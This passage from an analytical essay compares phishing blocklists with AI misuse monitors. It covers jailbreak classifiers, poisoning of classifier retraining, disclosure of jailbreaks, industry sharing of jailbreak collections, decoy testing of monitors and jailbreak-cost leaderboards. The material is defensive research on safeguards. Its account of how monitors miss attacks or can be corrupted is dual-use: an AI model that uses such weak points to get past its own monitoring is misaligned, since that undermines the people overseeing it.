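*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tracked jailbreaks over a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own judgements, with no new human labels, cut the share it missed from 4 percent to 0.3 percent, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

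Weekly retraining worked without the human reviews that Google's early phishing classifier needed, because the jailbreaks changed slowly. People shared popular ones on a website, much as phishers share kits. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't try to evade the classifier, so their results measure how well it performs as jailbreaks gradually change, not as attackers adapt to it.

The team built a second detector for entirely new jailbreaks. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question, attaches it to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. It did worse than the retrained classifier, missing 4.1 percent of jailbreaks at a 1 percent false-positive rate, but it found some new kinds that the classifier had missed. An attacker can easily reword a general-purpose jailbreak, but can't stop it from working on other questions without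 making it less useful.

Other research tests what happens when the attacker does respond. *NetGuise* (2026) studies software that disguises internet traffic from a censor's classifier. After the researchers retrained the classifier, the software found new gaps, and closing the remaining ones would have risked blocking more legitimate traffic. Attackers can also target the retraining itself. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that companies already use rapid response in production, including in Anthropic's stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and that attackers could corrupt the training examples so that the classifier blocks harmless requests or misses harmful ones. Companies therefore need to check the examples they retrain on, which slows the response.

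### Whether defenders always lose

Pessimists usually argue that an attacker needs to find only one gap, while the defender has to close them all. This is a serious problem when one answer can do great harm, but less so when the attacker needs the same trick to work thousands of times, because each use gives the defender another chance to notice it.

Some defences also work against previously unseen attacks. *PP3D* (2025) tested a detector for web pages that manipulate visitors into, for example, downloading fake software. It left each of ten campaigns out of the training data in turn, and the detector caught at least 99 percent of the omitted campaign's pages at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Nobody had designed those pages to fool this detector, but it did not need an update for each campaign.

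A fix can also keep working against an old trick after attackers move on to new ones. Once crawlers could get past the simplest cloaking filters, phishers who wanted to stay hidden needed something better, such as a CAPTCHA.

Defenders can also sometimes block too much at first and become more precise later. Anthropic sharply cut Fable 5's biology blocks within about two months of the launch, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Being able to correct early overblocking is an advantage if defenders can keep their customers for that long.

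Sometimes defenders block one kind of attack and attackers switch to another. Criminals used to infect many computers through browser flaws, often without the victim doing anything except opening a page. As this became harder, according to Oest and colleagues, attacks that deceive people had a resurgence. Google's weekly counts, which they showed when presenting the study, have phishing sites increasing as sites with malware declined. The two trends don't prove that the same criminals switched, but switching would have been a natural response. Browser makers had largely stopped the earlier attacks, but the public benefited less than the fall in malware would suggest.

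People blocked by an AI monitor can similarly switch to an unmonitored model. The block may still be worthwhile if it delays them long enough. An attacker who gets help with a software flaw six months late may find that most people have installed the patch. But instructions for a biological weapon could be just as dangerous six months later, unless somebody has used the time to prepare vaccines or better ways to detect an outbreak.

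## Reporting, sharing and testing from outside

Blocklist operators and AI companies can get outside help with catching attacks. People can report attacks, and other defenders can share what they know. Outsiders can also test a defence, which sometimes reveals a fault that its operator hasn't noticed.

### What a screenshot adds to a report

When the PhishTime study began, Oest and colleagues could report a page to Google only by its address. If cloaking hid the page from Google's crawler, Google had little other evidence. In July 2019, Google released a Chrome extension that also sends a screenshot, the page's source code, the chain of redirects and some technical details of the visit. That December, the team compared the two kinds of report on 108 pages that showed their phishing content only to visitors in the US.

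| | Address only | Address with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pages Google listed | 20.4% | 90.7% |
| First listing | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Median time to listing | 38 minutes | 10 h 13 min |
| Listings stopped growing | After about 4 hours | Within 24 hours |

The address-only reports look much faster by median, but the medians cover only the pages that Google listed, which were 11 for the address-only reports and 49 for the reports with evidence. The reports with evidence were slower at first, but by the fifth hour the two groups had about the same number of listings, and the reports with evidence kept producing listings after the others had stopped. The slow start could matter in a real attack, because a page that Google lists after ten hours may already have done most of its harm.

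Google's crawlers made more visits to the pages reported with evidence, over a longer period, and cloaking turned away 47.5 percent fewer of their requests. The test can't show whether the screenshot persuaded Google or whether Google puts more effort into reports from people who install a special extension. The team ran the test only once, but the difference in coverage is far too large to be chance.

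### Who could report AI misuse

People who misuse an AI model won't report themselves, and their victims may not know that a model was involved, but investigators who study a break-in are better placed to report it. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a US House subcommittee about malware from autumn 2025 that called general-purpose AI models to write malicious functions while it ran. Such malware normally needs an API key or some other way to log in to the model's service, and an investigator who finds the key can send it to the AI company. An employer might also notice someone using the firm's account for work unrelated to the job.

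These reports would need to contain different information from phishing reports. A screenshot shows Google a page its crawler couldn't open. An AI company already has the harmful exchange, if it keeps records, but doesn't know which of its millions of exchanges to look at. A key, a time or a few sentences of the model's output might be enough to find it. The company can check the report against its own records, so it would be hard to get a rival banned with a false report.

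Researchers who look for jailbreaks to report take a risk. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, points out that trying to get harmful answers breaks AI companies' usage policies, and that the legal protection these companies offer to people who report ordinary software flaws may not apply. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. Even with those contacts, he finds that companies dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act.

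Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Written submissions with examples would improve on the verbal evidence Anthropic said it had when it suspended the model in June.

### When defenders keep their lists to themselves

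A report may help only the organisation that receives it. Neither Microsoft's list nor Opera's included any of the 108 pages that Oest and colleagues had reported to Google alone.

The team had already tested two other channels, reporting half of 432 pages only to PayPal and the other half only to the APWG. Google listed 16.2 percent of the pages reported to PayPal and 98.1 percent of those reported to the APWG. The PayPal figure includes September 2019, when its crawler was failing, but even in May Google listed only 44.4 percent. (The team gives 9.3 percent for September. The average of the two months would be 26.9 percent, so either these figures leave out some pages that did worse or one of them is wrong.)

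Reporting to PayPal did have the advantage of speed. When Google listed a page reported to PayPal, the median delay was 66 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 47 minutes for pages reported to the APWG. The team therefore recommends reporting to several organisations. Reporting directly to Google wasn't always enough. In October, Google missed one undisguised page, which it never visited despite receiving a direct report, although many other crawlers did.

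Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, measured what happens when defenders withhold data from each other. Banks hired specialist companies to get phishing sites taken down. Moore and Clayton collected six months of phishing addresses from several sources, including two of these companies, and found that the companies weren't sharing addresses with each other. If company A knew about a fake bank site but the bank had hired company B, the site often stayed up because B didn't know about it.

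More than a third of the pages that imitated banks were unknown to the company the bank had hired, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*. Those sites lasted about five days longer, and sites the company learned of late lasted an average of two days longer. These figures come from Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a blog post about the study. The post also estimates, using what it calls a "rough and ready model", that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. Sites that a company failed to find may also have stayed up longer for other reasons, so sharing might not have saved the full five days.

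Eric Olson, a vice president at the take-down company Cyveillance, objected that finding phishing sites takes heavy investment. He argued that if the best companies had to give their findings to weaker competitors, they would leave the business and banks would be less protected. Moore replied in *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, on Light Blue Touchpaper, with a plan to pay for shared addresses.

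Suppose 500 phishing sites imitate company A's client and another 500 imitate company B's. Company A finds 400 of the sites imitating its own client, and B finds the other 100. B finds 300 of the sites imitating its own client, and A finds the other 200. When they share, A gives B 200 useful addresses and receives 100, so B pays A a finder's fee for the difference of 100 addresses. To catch members who falsely claim to have found an address themselves, an auditor would plant fake addresses that appear only in the shared feed.

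The plan would reward companies for finding more sites, which answers much of Olson's objection. But it doesn't solve a problem that a reader from PhishLabs, another take-down company, raised in the comments. Take-down companies often get their data from internet providers under contracts that forbid sharing it.

### What AI companies share

AI companies began a formal arrangement in March 2025, when the members of an industry body signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share three kinds of information:

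- **Vulnerabilities**, including jailbreaks and other ways past a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as details of people who try to break into models or manipulate them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving their monitors. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that the forum wants to include other AI companies and governments. The forum says that sharing has led to concrete improvements but gives no figures for how much members share or how fast. A study like Moore and Clayton's could measure how long someone keeps misusing company B's model after company A has banned them.

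Sharing is harder for AI companies than for blocklists, because most evidence of AI misuse is less informative outside the company that collected it, while a web address leads to the same site whoever receives it.

| What a company shares | What another company can do with it |
|---|---|
| Phishing address | Check the page and block the address |
| Jailbreak prompt | Try it on its own models, where it may not work |
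| Details of a banned account | Look for the same payment card, email or network address |
| Classifier score | Very little, unless it uses the same classifier |

The forum's definition of a threat may also leave out people who misuse a model without tricking it. Someone who asks for a batch of fraudulent emails and gets them hasn't broken into the model or manipulated it.

Sharing bans would also spread mistakes. Suppose each of six companies wrongly bans one customer in 1,000, independently of the others, and an innocent person uses all six services. That person has about a 0.6 percent chance of losing at least one service and almost no chance of losing all six. If every company copies every ban, the chance of losing all six rises to about 0.6 percent. Companies can avoid this by treating a shared name as a reason to investigate and then deciding for themselves. Under Moore's similar plan,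 members would share unchecked addresses and each would verify the ones that concerned its clients.

Privacy law may limit what companies can reveal about their customers, and competition law limits cooperation between rivals. Meserole, who runs the forum, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control rules, and on when the public can obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. The forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can legally oblige them to file an incident report.

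Sharing with governments has grown anyway. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to provide its new safeguards for independent testing. It will also send its threat reports to the government before publishing them.

### How decoys exposed a silent failure

Oest and colleagues discovered the fall in Google's coverage to 64.8 percent in September 2019 because they kept repeating the same test. Microsoft's coverage also fell, from 100 to 61.1 percent, and crawler visits to the average page fell from 7,003 in July to 286.

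The team first suspected its own equipment, but all the reports had gone out correctly. It put the test pages up again and got the same poor result. Most of the pages reported only to PayPal had received no visits as a result of those reports, which suggested that PayPal's crawler was the cause, though the researchers couldn't rule out others.

A fault like this is hard to notice from the inside because a broken crawler and a quiet month both reduce the number of phishing pages found. Geer and Oest argue that the number of addresses found means little without a measure of how quickly browsers block them. They recommend continuous testing by an unbiased organisation and describe the APWG's work on tracking the delay between a report and a block.

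An AI company could miss a failure in the same way, because its flag rate might hardly change. Decoys would help because the testers know how many should be flagged.

### Decoys for an AI monitor

An AI decoy should look harmful to the monitor without producing anything useful to an attacker. A tester could ask for an attack on an invented program, for example, whose flaw exists nowhere else. A scheduled test might work like this:

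1. The tester and the company agree on a set of decoys covering several kinds of misuse, with a similar set of innocent requests to measure false alarms.
2. The tester sends them through ordinary accounts every week, and again whenever the company changes a model or classifier.
3. The tester records which requests the service blocks or passes to a weaker model, how long this takes, and whether the company acts against the account.
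4. The company adds any flags that the user couldn't see, with the time of each.

At least one person at the company has to know about the test, to prevent pointless investigations and restore banned accounts. But the people who run the monitor shouldn't know which accounts belong to the tester. Oest and colleagues told PayPal about their pages for a similar reason, and PayPal said this didn't affect how it treated the pages.

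Account history would complicate the results, because after a few flagged decoys the company may distrust the account and block requests that it would accept from other accounts. PhishTime used new domains for most of its pages. Similarly, an AI tester would need new accounts to test the classifier, and reused ones to test how the company responds to repeated misuse. Opening dozens of accounts looks like fraud, so the tester would need the company's permission.

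The decoys also have to stay the same long enough to show a trend, but a company that retrains its classifier on flagged traffic may teach it to recognise them. The classifier's score would then stay high even if it became worse at catching real misuse. One solution is to keep half of the decoys fixed and replace the other half for each test. If the score rises only on the fixed half, the classifier has probably learned to recognise those decoys.

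A small test can detect only large failures. With 54 pages in each round, a fall to 65 percent was too large to be chance. If coverage had fallen from 100 to 95 percent, there would still have been a 6 percent chance of catching all 54. An AI monitor that normally flags 95 of 100 decoys a week will often score between 91 and 99. A single week below 90 would therefore be a clear warning, but a smaller decline would take several weeks to confirm.

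### What outside tests measure now

Most tests of AI safeguards ask whether somebody can break them.

| Test | Question it answers | Who usually publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Can outsiders find a way past? | The company |
| Red-teaming before release | Can experts find one in the time available? | The company |
| Government testing | How much expert effort does it take? | The government or the company |
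| Independent ranking | Which model is easiest to break? | The tester |
| Scheduled decoys | Does the monitor still catch what it used to, and how fast? | Whoever the agreement names |

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AISI and private organisations test its safeguards. These testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak. That is good evidence that the safeguards were strong at launch, but testing before release wouldn't reveal a component that stopped working a month later.

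AISI's results show that safeguards have generally improved. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) says that AISI could still break every system it tested, but that finding a universal jailbreak took several hours instead of minutes, about 40 times as long. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. These times depend on the testers' skill, so a longer time could partly mean that one team found one model difficult.

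FAR.AI measures the cost of an attack instead of the time. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
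| Grok 4.5 | $24 in its weakest field, $58 across all fields |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The costs are based on an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools but little skill. An expert could often do better, but somebody who sends thousands of suspicious prompts might lose their account before finding anything. Google belongs to the forum whose members exchange jailbreaks, so Gemini's result suggests that sharing information doesn't guarantee strong safeguards.

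Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, an attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan repeats its tests on new releases and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests, so a model can't get a good score by refusing everything.

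These comparisons are useful, but none of them measures a monitor's coverage. A refusal can come from the model's training rather than the monitor, and a test of the whole service may not show how much the monitor contributed. The scores also can't be converted into one another. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research group GovAI, notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

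### Whether publishing the results helps attackers

Publishing a weakness can help attackers. PhishTime showed phishers that a CAPTCHA could hide a page from Google's crawler, though some already knew this, since Oest and colleagues had found the trick on real phishing sites. FAR.AI's ranking shows criminals which models to try first. As precautions, Oest and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, and FAR.AI kept some of its attacks secret.

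Secrecy protects people more when a weakness is hard to find. If anyone can find a jailbreak for $24, hiding its existence mostly keeps customers and regulators from learning that the model is unsafe. If finding it takes experts months, publishing the method could save an attacker a lot of work. A tester can usually publish the score without the method. The New York Times withheld more than that when it watched AISI get a recipe for a lethal mixture from one system and agreed not to name the system.

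Private disclosure has often led to fixes. After hearing from the PhishTime team, Opera added new sources of phishing addresses, which also removed the differences between its warnings on phones and desktop computers. PhishFarm's earlier disclosures also led to fixes. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the UK government's red team described finding attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and working with both companies on fixes. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI's findings led OpenAI and Google to make fixes.

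This record probably looks better than it should, because researchers and companies like to announce disclosures that led to a repair. Some disclosures get no result. The link-shortening service Bitly disabled 98.1 percent of the PhishTime team's redirecting links in the first round, but only one more after the team switched to a new API key. The team told Bitly about this and got no answer. *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor.

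Most of the successful repairs followed a private report, so they don't show that public scores are safe either. It would be sensible for the tester to tell the company about a failure immediately and publish the score on a date agreed before the test. If the company could choose the date, it could leave the fault unrepaired and keep the public from finding out.
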